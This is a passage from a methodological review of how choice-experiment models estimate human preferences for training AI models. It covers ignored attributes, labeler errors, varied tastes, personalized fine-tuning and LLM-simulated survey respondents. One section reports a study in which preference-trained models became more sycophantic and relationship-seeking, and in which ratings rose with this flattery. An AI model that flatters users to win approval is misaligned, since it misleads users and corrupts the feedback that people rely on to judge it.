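The product over tasks is essential because one choice per person isn't enough to tell whether 30% of people ignore an attribute and the rest give it a weight of 1, or everyone gives it a weight of 0.67. In both cases, 66% of people are predicted to pick the better answer. With ten choices per person, the predictions differ. If everyone has a weight of 0.67, 1.6% of people will pick the better answer all ten times, compared with 3.1% if some ignore the attribute. The model relies on such differences between people,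 so it needs data that show which choices came from the same person.

*Modelling attribute non-attendance in choice experiments for rural landscape valuation* (Scarpa, Gilbride and colleagues, 2009) applied this approach and a related Bayesian one to a survey about preserving landscapes in Ireland. According to Hoyos and colleagues, the models implied that only 10% of respondents had considered every attribute and that 80 to 90% had ignored the cost.

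### Low weights that look like zero

It is hard to believe that nine people in ten ignored what they would have to pay. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argue that these models misclassify attributes with low weights as ignored. If a model allows only one nonzero weight for an attribute, it may put someone with a small weight in the zero-weight class because zero is closer to their true weight. Yoo (2012), in *The confounding effects of consumer heterogeneity on model-based inference of attribute non-attendance*, makes a similar argument.

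Suppose, for example, that nobody ignores accuracy, but half of people give it a weight of 0.4 and the other half a weight of 2. Each person makes two choices between answers that differ only in accuracy. A model in which 26% of people ignore accuracy and everyone else gives it a weight of 1.53 predicts exactly the same data. A researcher who fits this model would wrongly report that about a quarter of the sample ignored accuracy, and adding respondents would not expose the mistake. More choices per person would help, as long as the researcher also tried a model without a zero-weight group.

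Hess and colleagues made this comparison with three surveys: 368 British rail and bus commuters, 996 British rail commuters and 915 respondents to a survey by the airline LAN. They first let the model estimate the lower weight instead of fixing it at zero, which significantly improved the fit in all three surveys. Among the 368 commuters, the lower weight on fare was only about 7% of the higher one but clearly different from zero. They then fixed the lower weight at zero again and let everyone else's weights vary continuously. The table shows the share of people who seemed to ignore each attribute.

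| Survey and attribute | One nonzero weight | Continuously varying weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rail and bus: fare | 44% | 0% |
| Rail and bus: travel time | 53% | 0% |
| Rail: fare | 39% | 16% |
| Rail: travel time | 42% | 11% |
| Rail: free wifi | 94% | 80% |
| Flights: fare | 25% | 9% |
| Flights: refund for unused tickets | 81% | 72% |

However, a flexible model can make the opposite mistake. Hess and colleagues used a lognormal distribution, which can place many people's sensitivity to the fare close to zero but never exactly at zero, so it can count some commuters who ignored the fare as caring about it slightly. The drop from 44% to 0% therefore doesn't prove that every commuter considered the fare. Hess and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of distribution affects the shares. The models agree much more closely on wifi, which most commuters plausibly didn't care about.

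The choice of model also substantially changes the estimated tradeoff rates. Among the 368 commuters, saving an hour was worth £2.16 in the simple logit model, £0.46 in the model with one nonzero weight, and about £6 in both models with continuous variation. The £0.46 estimate is too low because it includes people with no weight on time but excludes those with no weight on fare, whose willingness to pay would be infinite. The £6 averages have standard deviations of about £30 because a few people with very small weights on fare have very large ratios.

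For an assistant, it may be safer to report the share of people who would accept a particular trade, such as a short answer that is 3 points less accurate. That share is well defined even if some people give accuracy no weight. It also changes little if someone's weight is 0.02 instead of zero, whereas that person's ratio is very large at 0.02 and infinite at zero.

### Random errors and repeated tasks

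People also misread, misclick or change their minds. One way to measure this is to repeat a task, as the Hebei chatbot survey did. Suppose that each recorded choice has a probability τ of being the reverse of what the person really prefers. If P is the true share of people who prefer an option, the recorded share is

(1 − τ)P + τ(1 − P) = τ + (1 − 2τ)P

If people give the wrong answer with probability τ, every difference between two shares, including every AMCE, shrinks by the factor 1 − 2τ. Two answers to the same task agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is A = (1 − τ)² + τ², and 1 − 2τ = √(2A − 1). Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues use this relationship in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*. If people give the same answer to a repeated task 80% of the time, the factor is 0.77, and an estimated AMCE of 8 points is corrected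 to 10.3 points.

The correction assumes that reversals are as common in easy comparisons as in close ones. It also undercorrects if people remember their first answer and repeat it. Because it multiplies all AMCEs by the same number, it leaves their ratios and order unchanged.

Tradeoff rates from a logit model are fairly robust to such errors too. If 10% of choices are reversed and each pair differs in only one attribute, the weights in the four-attribute example fall to 0.92 for accuracy and 0.32 for brevity. Brevity then seems to be worth 3.5 points of accuracy instead of 3.3. This error is much smaller than the one from 30% of people ignoring accuracy, so a researcher with a limited budget should worry more about ignored attributes than about occasional reversals.

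When people choose between full texts, repeating a task also helps separate mistakes from real preferences for features that the attributes leave out. For example, someone who likes an answer for its joke will probably pick it both times.

Some surveys include tasks that expose contradictory choices. Scarpa, Campbell and Hutchinson (2007), in *Benefit Estimates for Landscape Improvements*, added such tasks to a survey on Irish landscapes and found that including the people who failed them raised estimates of willingness to pay. However, in a study of bread that they cite, nearly half of the sample failed a test at least once but only 5% did so systematically, so excluding everyone who failed even once would remove many people for occasional mistakes. They also cite studies that link inconsistent choices to education, so a developer who drops these people may change whose preferences count.

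### Fatigue and position

Tired people may make more errors or ignore more attributes. In *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* (2018), Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues gave online participants up to 30 tasks. Participants took shortcuts only slightly more often as the tasks went on, so the researchers concluded that similar surveys can include dozens of tasks.

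Those participants read short tables, whereas thirty comparisons, each between two 300-word answers, come to 18,000 words, or about 75 minutes of steady reading. The result may therefore not hold for full texts. A developer could check by showing the same pairs early in the session to some labelers and late to others.

An option's position can also affect choices. In the airline survey that Hess and colleagues analyzed, each task listed three unlabeled flights. Their simple logit model implies that people would choose the first of three otherwise identical flights 38% of the time and the last 27% of the time. The difference in utility is 0.34, nearly as much as brevity adds in the four-attribute example. If a labeling interface always put the shorter answer on the left, an effect of this size could almost double the apparent weight on brevity. Random placement prevents this, and including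 a separate weight for position lets the researcher measure the effect.

The order of the rows in a table may matter too, since people in a hurry may stop reading after the first few. Researchers can vary the order between people but keep it fixed for each person, so that nobody has to search for the same attribute in every task.

### Changing the question or training the labeler

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit the model a developer assumes. Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle on a grid. Each move subtracted a point, a coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. Under one model, people prefer the clip with the higher score, and under another, they prefer the clip with better decisions, even if the vehicle hasn't reached the goal yet.

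Some participants saw the relevant quantity for each clip, some received training in one of the models, and others only answered a differently worded question. Showing the quantity and training participants both brought choices close to whichever model the researchers wanted. Rewording the question helped significantly only for some models and settings. For one of the models, the training did not carry over to a new task, perhaps because it had tired participants.

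The models in these experiments make the same predictions when an assistant gives a single answer, so the results apply only indirectly to ordinary preference labels. But a developer could use a counterpart of each method by showing labelers a fact-checker's findings, training them to look for errors before choosing, or asking which answer they would want if they had to act on it. Training labelers to notice errors helps them express their own values, but if it also teaches them how much an error should count, the estimated weights would reflect the instructions. The other two methods mostly avoid this risk.

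Labelers may also answer a different question than the one they were asked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted it to have. Those choices could be sincere but still mislead a developer who wants to know which answers people would like to receive.

### The labeler's momentary state

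Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose checking whether stress and other temporary states affect preference labels. In their model, the reward difference between two answers depends on the labeler's state, and the dataset records the average over the states labelers were in. States that vary independently around a person's normal judgment act much like noise, but if working conditions push many labelers in the same direction, collecting more labels won't remove the bias.

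Suppose that half of the labels come from tired labelers, who give brevity a weight of 1 instead of 0.4 because long answers mean more work for them. The pooled weight is then 0.69, which makes brevity seem worth 5.7 points of accuracy. People who ask an assistant one question a day may not have this reason to want short answers.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but they report no measured effect. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from workers who moderate harmful content, with less on people who compare answers. Datasets often include timestamps but rarely workload or breaks. A developer with its own records could start by estimating how much weight raters give brevity in the first and last hour of each shift.

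### Tables and full texts

No published study seems to have measured attribute non-attendance in preference labels for language models. The evidence comes from surveys about commuting, flights, landscapes and food, in which people read tables. The problem may well be worse with full answers, because people take shortcuts with long texts and can see length and formatting at a glance but have to read carefully to judge accuracy and depth. Readers also miss many factual errors even when they try to find them. Labelers in a hurry will therefore tend to ignore the attributes that matter most to a developer, and the results will overstate how much accuracy people would give up for brevity.

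A table removes much of this imbalance by showing "95% of claims correct" in the same type size as "about 100 words". People can still skip a row, and more than a quarter of recruits in the mental health survey couldn't say afterwards what kind of provider they had rated. A table may also draw attention to attributes that people would hardly notice when using an assistant.

Tables and texts also differ in what people have to guess. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues, 2026) shows that American voters who learn a candidate's race but not the party infer the party, and that much of the apparent effect of race comes from this inference. Similarly, people can infer an answer's accuracy from its length when they read the text, but they don't have to when a table states the accuracy. Length can therefore have different weights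 in a table and a text even if people consider every attribute in both.

Aklin and colleagues measure what people infer about a missing attribute by asking a separate group to guess it. A developer could have one group choose between answers and another guess how many of each answer's claims are correct. If the guesses rise with length but accuracy doesn't, part of the weight the first group appears to give length probably reflects perceived accuracy.

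Aklin and colleagues also cite evidence that each attribute's effect tends to shrink as a survey adds more attributes. This could be non-attendance, since people have more rows to skip, or it could be because each added row tells people something they previously had to guess.

Many existing preference datasets can't be used to test for non-attendance, because latent class models require several choices from each person and public data don't always identify the labeler. PRISM links each person's ratings, but its responses weren't designed to separate accuracy from length. A new study could give each labeler 20 designed pairs, show half of the labelers a fact-checker's findings, record reading times, and ask everyone at the end what they had ignored. If the findings increased the weight on accuracy mainly among fast readers, low effort would be the likely reason for missing errors. If the weight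 rose just as much among slow readers, they had probably been unable to find the errors themselves.

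## Differences between people and between tasks

A standard logit model gives everyone the same weights. If some people want short answers and others want long ones, the model estimates one weight on brevity that may describe neither group. Mixed logit, latent class and hierarchical Bayes models let the weights differ between people. All three need several choices from each person.

### Three models of different tastes

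In a mixed logit model, each person has their own weights, drawn from a distribution across the population. The researcher estimates the mean and spread of that distribution. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, sets out the likelihood of one person's choices, which in words is

L = average, over the distribution of weights, of Π P(choice in task t, given the weights)

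A person keeps the same weights from task to task, so the model multiplies the probabilities of that person's choices before averaging over the distribution of weights. This average usually has no exact formula, so the software draws many sets of weights from the distribution, calculates the product for each and takes the mean. It then adjusts the distribution until the observed choices are as probable as possible.

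The researcher has to choose the shape of the distribution that describes how weights vary across people. A normal distribution includes both positive and negative weights, so it can represent brevity, which some people may like and others dislike. A lognormal distribution keeps every weight positive, which suits accuracy if nobody prefers errors.

The researcher also decides whether the weights can vary together. With four attributes, a full normal model has four means, four variances and six covariances, or 14 numbers. Setting the covariances to zero removes six, but Hess shows that this affects the tradeoffs the model implies. Suppose the logarithms of the weights on accuracy and brevity vary independently and by the same amount. People who care more about accuracy will then tend to give up less of it for brevity, with a correlation of −0.71 between the logarithms of the accuracy weight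 and this tradeoff rate. If the researcher instead makes the tradeoff rate independent of the accuracy weight, the model assumes that people who care more about accuracy also care more about brevity. With lognormal weights, estimating all the covariances avoids having to choose between these assumptions.

The latent class models used to detect ignored attributes can also describe differences in taste, if each group has its own weight on every attribute. With three groups and four attributes, the model has 12 weights and two free group shares, again 14 numbers. The shares can also depend on known traits of each person, such as profession. Estimation often stops at a local optimum, so researchers should run it from many starting points. Groups are easy to describe to a developer, but the model will produce them even if tastes vary smoothly, so nobody should take them too literally.

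Hierarchical Bayes usually assumes the same population distribution as mixed logit but also estimates each person's own weights. The software repeatedly draws weights for each person that fit both their choices and the current population distribution, then updates the distribution to fit everyone's weights. After thousands of rounds, the average of a person's draws is the estimate of their weights, and the spread of those draws shows the uncertainty. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), which models how people would allocate humanitarian aid, describes hierarchical Bayes as the established method for small samples.

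### How many choices each person needs

Estimating how tastes vary in a population takes fewer choices per person than estimating one person's tastes. In most of the surveys described earlier, each person made 6 to 16 choices, which can be enough to estimate this variation if several hundred people take part. Nowak cites practitioners' advice to have about 200 respondents in each subgroup of interest.

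An individual's weight is much harder to estimate precisely. Suppose brevity differs in every pair, the choices are close to even, and the weight on brevity has a standard deviation of 0.5 across people. Sixteen choices by one person give a standard error of 0.5, as large as the standard deviation across people. Hierarchical Bayes would then put that person's weight about halfway between the population mean and the value estimated from their choices alone. With n choices, the person's own data count for roughly n/(n + 16) of the estimate, which is a third for 8 choices and three quarters for 48.

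This pull toward the mean prevents extreme estimates, but it makes people with unusual tastes look more ordinary than they are. If most of the sample belongs to one group, everyone else's estimates move toward that group's tastes, most of all for people who gave few labels.

Sharply different groups are easier to tell apart. Suppose 60% of people mildly favor friendly small talk in an answer (a weight of 0.2) and 40% strongly dislike it (a weight of −2). Someone who chooses the answer without small talk from an otherwise identical pair has a 57% chance of belonging to the second group. That chance rises to 83% if they make the same choice three times out of three, and to 95% if they make it five times out of five.

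### Strong tastes or consistent choices

If all of one person's estimated weights are twice another's, the first person may care twice as much about everything or may choose more consistently (a larger scale). Collecting more choices doesn't show which is true, and neither does repeating tasks, since both explanations predict that the first person will repeat their answers more often.

Tradeoff rates are the same under both explanations, but pooled results differ. Suppose half of people prefer short answers and the other half prefer long ones just as strongly, but the second group reads twice as carefully, so the weights on brevity are 0.4 and −0.8. The first group picks the short answer 60% of the time and the second picks it 31% of the time. The average is 45%, so the population seems to prefer long answers even though it is evenly split.

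The people who dislike small talk might likewise just be more consistent in their choices. Comparing small talk with a second attribute helps to check this. In the four-attribute example, one point of accuracy adds 0.12 to utility. If that holds for both groups, the people who like small talk would give up 1.7 points of accuracy to get it, and the others would give up 16.7 points to avoid it. But if a point of accuracy adds 1.2 for the second group, they would give up only 1.7 points to avoid small talk, and the two groups feel equally strongly about it.

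Even this comparison is valid only if both groups value accuracy equally. Hess describes a similar ambiguity with money, where variation in how much weight people give to cost can look like variation in scale. A researcher therefore needs evidence from outside the choices, such as reading times, to argue that one group was more careful.

### What an average hides

Suppose 60% of people choose an answer with small talk over an otherwise identical answer without it 55% of the time, and the other 40% choose it 12% of the time. Overall, people choose the answer with small talk about 38% of the time (0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.12). A logit model with one weight for everyone would therefore give small talk a weight of −0.5, even though most people favor it. If half of all answers contained small talk and nothing else varied, its average marginal component effect (AMCE) would be about −12 percentage points.

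Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, criticize political scientists for reading AMCEs as majority preferences. They prove that an AMCE can have the opposite sign from the majority's preference, even if every participant is rational and the estimate is unbiased. We can infer little about the size of a majority from the choice share alone. Small talk could have a 38% share if nobody favors it, or if almost 76% favor it very slightly and the rest never choose it.

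Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2023) defend the AMCE in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*. The AMCE measures how an attribute changes a candidate's expected share of the vote, which is what many election researchers want to know. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so a voter who feels strongly about an attribute is more likely to switch candidates because of it than one who barely cares. Both sides accept that the AMCE combines the direction and strength of preferences, but they disagree about whether that makes it a good summary.

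For a developer who can offer only one assistant, the argument by Bansak and colleagues seems stronger. Leaving out small talk slightly disappoints 60% of people and spares the other 40% something they strongly dislike. But the developer could not truthfully report that most people dislike small talk. The dispute also applies to reward models trained on pooled labels, because they rank responses by Borda score, which mixes the direction and strength of preferences in a similar way. Nowak adds that an option that harms a minority can rank first under this score.

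A model that lets tastes vary can estimate both the average weight and the share of people with a positive weight, but the estimated share depends heavily on the assumed distribution. In the small-talk example, the weights have a mean of −0.68 and a standard deviation of 1.08. If they were normally distributed with that mean and standard deviation, 26% of people would favor small talk, but the true share is 60%. Comparing a mixed logit with a latent class model can expose such errors.

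### Comparing groups of people

Researchers often compare AMCEs between groups, such as novices and experts. This can mislead because an AMCE measures one level against a baseline level, and the groups may disagree about the baseline. A marginal mean avoids the problem. It is the share of profiles with a given level that people chose. Suppose an experiment produced these marginal means:

| Group | No warnings | One relevant warning | Warnings throughout |
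|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Experts | 55% | 60% | 35% |

The marginal means show that novices and experts chose answers with one relevant warning equally often, but the AMCEs differ between the groups, and the direction of the difference depends on the baseline. With "no warnings" as the baseline, the AMCE of one relevant warning is 20 points for novices and 5 for experts, so novices seem to like it more. With "warnings throughout" as the baseline, the AMCEs are 10 and 25, so experts seem to like it more.

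When people must pick one of two profiles and all levels are equally common, marginal means average 50%, so they can't show whether people liked any of the levels. Marginal means also move toward 50% in a group that chooses less consistently, so a gap between groups may still reflect this difference in consistency, or scale.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used marginal means to compare how 14,239 people in seven countries wanted AI to be regulated. Each attribute had only two levels, so AMCEs would have given much the same information. Overall, people preferred government regulation to self-regulation by companies, but this average hid disagreement between countries. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government regulation, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference.

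### How much people differ about assistants

The 1,500 PRISM participants, from 75 countries, also wrote short statements describing how they wanted an AI to behave. Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (*PRISM-X*, 2026) showed 530 of them their statements, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. People may readily agree with their own words, though, and 47% edited the text when they could, usually only a little. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalized guidance, which rose from 42% to 50% of participants.

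Movva and colleagues measured how much annotators' preferences differ in the Community Alignment data. Their model gave each annotator a separate weight on a feature, drawn from a normal distribution. Annotators disagreed most about paragraphs versus bulleted lists, where the weights had a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive feature. Most annotators preferred lists, but the model estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs, which a single average weight would not have shown.

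Movva and colleagues used up to 16 of a person's conversations to estimate how much weight that person gave this one feature. These individual weights improved predictions of the person's other choices by only about 1.1%. When they had only a few conversations per person, choosing those whose responses differed most in format worked better than choosing at random.

Angermayr and colleagues tested whether several variables changed the weights in their mental health survey, and mostly found no effect. This is weak evidence that people agree. The weights had standard errors of about 0.18, so the difference in a weight between two halves of the sample would have a standard error of about 0.36. The survey could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.0, which is as large as the average weight.

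### How much the task matters

In *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2024), 327 employees of a large technology company talked to a chatbot in seven applications. For each one, they set five sliders from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and the chatbot adapted its style. The table shows the average settings for four of the applications, where the paper reports them.

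| Trait | Coding | Customer service | Wellbeing | Story writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 2.14 | 2.96 | 3.41 | 2.85 |
| Formality | 2.79 | 2.89 | 2.39 | not stated |
| Humor | below 2 | 1.77 | not stated | 2.67 |

Demographic differences were much smaller than differences between tasks. Employees in technical jobs wanted less empathy than those in business jobs, but the gap was 0.22 points, compared with 1.27 between coding and wellbeing tasks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found no significant differences by age or gender.

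People within an application still disagreed. The average for empathy in the wellbeing application has a standard error of 0.07, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 among 327 people. That is about as large as the difference between the two most different applications, and age, gender and job explained little of this variation. Twelve participants didn't want a chatbot to show empathy in any application.

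The sliders didn't require people to give anything up, so the settings are not tradeoff rates. However, some participants complained that empathy and sociability made answers wordy. A choice experiment could measure how much extra length people would accept for more empathy by varying the two separately within each application.

Preferences also change between datasets. Movva and colleagues found that jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in PRISM and HH. Both the people and the conversations differ between these datasets, so we can't tell which explains the change. Developers can use differences between tasks more easily, because the assistant can see that a prompt is about code without knowing anything about who wrote it.

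### Training on strengths and directions that vary

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) brings part of mixed logit into the training of an assistant. Ordinary DPO predicts that a person will prefer response A with probability logistic(β × d), where d is A's advantage in implicit reward and β is the same for every label. MixDPO draws β from a distribution and averages the predictions. It learns this distribution, either lognormal or gamma, while training the assistant.

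Because β is always positive, MixDPO allows preferences to vary in strength but not in direction. If d is positive, the model predicts that A wins more than half the time whatever β is, so it can't represent people who consistently want the opposite. It therefore captures differences in scale, as defined above, but not in taste. It also doesn't use information about who gave each label, so a wide distribution of β could mean that people differ or just that some prompts are harder to judge.

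Imai and colleagues trained two small models on three datasets, then used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the models' responses to 425 test prompts with their responses before preference training. The table shows how often the trained models won on PRISM and HH.

| Training method | PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | HH, Pythia-2.8B | HH, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.1% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 71.6% |
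| MixDPO, lognormal | 59.6% | 67.6% | 71.7% | 73.8% |
| MixDPO, gamma | 62.3% | 67.9% | 58.2% | 54.9% |

The gamma version of MixDPO made a large gain of 11.2 points on PRISM, but it lost 11 and 17 points on HH. These losses don't fit the argument by Imai and colleagues that MixDPO behaves like ordinary DPO when preferences are uniform. The lognormal version looks safer and increased training time by only about 2%, but its gains on HH are small enough to be due to chance.

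Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, also allow direction to vary. For each pair in a large collection of preference labels, they subtracted the rejected response's internal features from the preferred one's. They then used principal component analysis to find the uncorrelated directions in which these differences varied most. Each direction gives a separate score for a response, and they call the collection a decomposed reward model. To adapt it to a new user without retraining, they check how well each of 100 scores predicts a few of that user's choices and give the better ones more weight.

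With five examples per category, they predicted choices in five categories, such as humor and scientific rigor:

| Method | Gemma-2B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed score | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| Random scores, reweighted (better of two versions) | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| Decomposed scores, reweighted | 90.0% | 93.1% |

The fixed score did not use the five examples, so the random scores are a fairer benchmark. On Gemma-2B, the random scores account for about 70% of the gain, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from adapting at all. The test also used categories instead of people. A category in which humor is always rewarded is easier to learn than a person who wants jokes in a story but not in an answer to a tax question. Performance was unstable with only three examples.

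Neither method produces weights that a person can read. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, estimate each person's weights on named dimensions instead. A language model lists reasons for choosing one option over another and condenses them into dimensions, such as the emotional depth of a movie. People can then see and correct what the system has inferred about them. In experiments on moral dilemmas and movies, with about 450 people each, the named dimensions improved predictions of new choices, and people's corrections improved the predictions further. Wojtowicz and colleagues also created 15 dimensions for language model responses, but did not test them on people's choices, and the dimensions captured only about 6% of the variation between responses.

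### Testing personalized training on the same people

The experiment by Kirk and colleagues is more direct, because the people who judged the personalized models had supplied the preferences used to train them. The researchers used the PRISM ratings, an average of about 46 per person, to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. One model learned from everyone's pooled preferences, using ordinary DPO. The other also learned a code for each user, as long as ten tokens, which it processed before the prompt. Each code was a weighted mix of components shared by all users, so people with few ratings could benefit from what the model had learned about others.

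The 530 returning participants compared these two models with the original Llama and with a Llama that received a written profile of the user in its instructions. They didn't know which was which. In each of four conversations, they chose the best first response, talked to all four models for at least two minutes, then ranked and rated them.

| Model | Chosen after the first response | Rating compared with the original, on a 100-point scale |
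|---|---|---|
| Personalized fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Written user profile | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training produced three quarters of the gain in ratings. Personalization added 1.5 points, a significant difference, but the two fine-tuned models did not differ significantly in how often people ranked them first. An average gain of 1.5 points could also mean that a few people benefited a lot and most barely benefited.

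The data may partly explain the small difference. PRISM's original models had instructions to stay under 50 words, so the ratings contained little information about who wants long answers. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that pooled training can adapt to people indirectly, because people with different preferences ask about different things. The poor result for written profiles applies to small models with simple prompts, and much of it came from their shorter responses.

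Each additional 100 characters in the first response was associated with 57% higher odds that it would be chosen. After adjusting for length, the personalized model kept a significant advantage over the original model, while the pooled model lost more of its lead.

Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic, by 0.50 points on a 10-point scale as scored by another language model. It increased relationship-seeking, meaning attempts to form a personal relationship with the user, by 0.63 points and the specificity of answers by 0.46 points. At the same length, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, compared with 1.11 for relationship-seeking and 4.88 for specificity. Multiplying each change by its association gives rating increases of about 1.1 points for sycophancy, 0.7 for relationship-seeking and 2.2 for specificity. These are correlations, but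 they suggest that a noticeable part of the gain came from flattery and friendliness. The averages include both fine-tuned models, so preference training in general seems to be responsible, with or without personalization.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. When the simulated users held their own conversations, their overall ranking of the four models was the same as people's. But they picked the same favorite as the real person in only 32% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. When they read the real person's conversations instead, they picked the same favorite in 40% of trials. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favorite in 69% of trials. A simulation that can identify the best model on average may therefore be a poor test of personalization.

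Testing with simulated users could also miss the rise in sycophancy. In real conversations, a more sycophantic message from the user tended to make the model's next reply more sycophantic, and the reverse was also true. With simulated users, the model became less sycophantic after such messages.

### One compromise, a few variants or personalization

Large differences between people don't always make personalization worthwhile. In the small-talk example, the best single assistant leaves small talk out, and adding it only for the 60% who like it would raise average utility by 0.12. If people were instead split evenly between weights of 1 and −1, no single assistant could raise average utility above zero, but including small talk only for those who like it would raise it by 0.5. Both figures assume that a unit of utility means the same for everyone, which we can't establish from people's choices.

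A compromise works well when people mostly agree on whether they want more or less of something, or when those who disagree care little. The developer still has to decide whether to maximize the number of people who get what they prefer or their total utility. Following the majority would mean including small talk in every answer, but total utility would be higher without it because the minority who dislike it care more.

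Developers can accommodate larger disagreements with little effort by offering a few variants of the assistant. Someone who prefers paragraphs to lists could change one setting, so the assistant wouldn't have to infer the preference. Developers can use a latent class model to help choose which combinations to offer, such as a brief style and a detailed one. The defaults could also depend on the task, with less empathy in coding help than in conversations about stress.

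Fully personalizing an assistant requires many choices from each person or a good way to borrow information from other people's choices, and the assistant may learn things a person would not want it to act on. Movva and colleagues propose limiting personalization to low-risk features such as formatting and leaving out political values. Participants in the PRISM-X experiment found methods that ask for preferences or ratings more acceptable (an average of 74 on a 100-point scale) than methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits (53).

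It is reasonable to personalize brevity, depth, format and warnings that protect only the reader, because the person who chooses them also bears most of the consequences. Sycophancy needs a limit even for people who consistently reward it, because a rating given minutes after a conversation can't show whether someone would later have been better off with an assistant that disagreed.

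## Language models in place of human respondents

Another way to collect fewer human labels is to have a language model answer the choice tasks. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research*, put the cost of a conjoint survey at $5 to $20 per respondent, while a model's answer often costs between 1 and 10 cents. The saving is useful only if the model's answers lead to the same weights as human answers would.

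### Repeating published surveys

In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six published choice experiments on political topics such as immigration and housing, using five language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in place of the human participants. For each original participant, a model received the person's demographic details and the same pairs of profiles.

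Simulated people chose each attribute level about as often as real people did, in every survey and with every model. But one of the two tests behind this result is very easy to pass. Hung and colleagues accepted any distance below 0.3 between the two groups' choices. If people pick the better of two levels 75% of the time, an agent that flips a coin is at a distance of 0.18 from them and passes.

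The simulated AMCEs usually had the right sign but often the wrong size. The typical error was frequently above 5 percentage points, as large as the median AMCE in 15 highly cited experiments. In the four-attribute example, an error of that size could turn the 8 points for brevity into 3 or 13. Hung and colleagues report how large the errors were but not whether the simulated effects were mostly too large or too small, so it isn't clear that multiplying them all by a constant would help. Effects within subgroups matched less well than overall effects, and switching to another model often changed the estimates by more than their sampling error.

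No model reached a score of 0.7 for predicting individual choices, but even someone who knew the exact weights in the four-attribute example could predict just under 70% of choices between random pairs of answers. The errors in the average effects are a bigger problem. Hung and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound because the models' training data may have included the original studies. However, they left out slower reasoning models, which might do better.

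### Imitating particular people

A simulation can use a person's own writing, not only demographics. In *Your Reviews Replicate You*, the researchers built "digital twins" of 200 Reddit users who often discussed computer monitors. Each twin could search up to 1,000 of its user's posts. The researchers tested the twins on 163 statements in which users had compared two options for a feature, such as two screen resolutions, and gave the twins only earlier posts. They report 87.73% accuracy, but their counts of 149 right answers and 14 wrong ones give 91.4%. Both figures are well above the 50% expected from guessing, though always naming the more popular option would also beat 50%.

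The twins then chose between 16 pairs of monitors that differed in five features at once, but the researchers did not compare these choices with those of the real users. Each pair consisted of a profile and its exact opposite, so the regression's intercept should have been near zero if only the features mattered. It was 0.795, slightly more than the weight on any feature, so the twins chose one side about 69% of the time when the features balanced out. The most likely explanation is that they favored whichever monitor came first.

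*Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar, 2025), a study of home heating, has a better test. It compares simulated choices with real ones from an unpublished survey that the models can't have seen. It uses the answers of 561 people in the UK, who each made six choices in each of three experiments. The models had to predict the sixth. Each choice had three options, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

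A mixed logit model, in which weights vary between people, predicted people's choices correctly 60% of the time. Without information about the person's earlier choices or background, the language models were right 37 to 47% of the time. Given the person's first five choices, three ordinary models reached 48 to 50%, still below the mixed logit, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 77%. Adding demographics and attitudes lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy to 72%.

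DeepSeek-R1 needed five of a person's real choices to predict a sixth, so it is not a substitute for the survey. The options kept the same names throughout, such as "gas boiler" and "heat pump", so a simple rule that predicts a person's most frequent choice might also do well. A mixed logit can also estimate a person's weights from their first five choices, and the fairest comparison would give it and DeepSeek-R1 the same five.

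The simulated choices were biased against gas boilers and against leaving a home's insulation unimproved. Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar suggest that this may be because developers train models toward socially desirable answers. In a survey about assistants, the same tendency could exaggerate how much people want accuracy and caution. Other biases are less predictable. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* that two models avoided risk more than people did in transport surveys from four cities, and that the models' choices differed more from people's when the prompts were in Chinese.

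### Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

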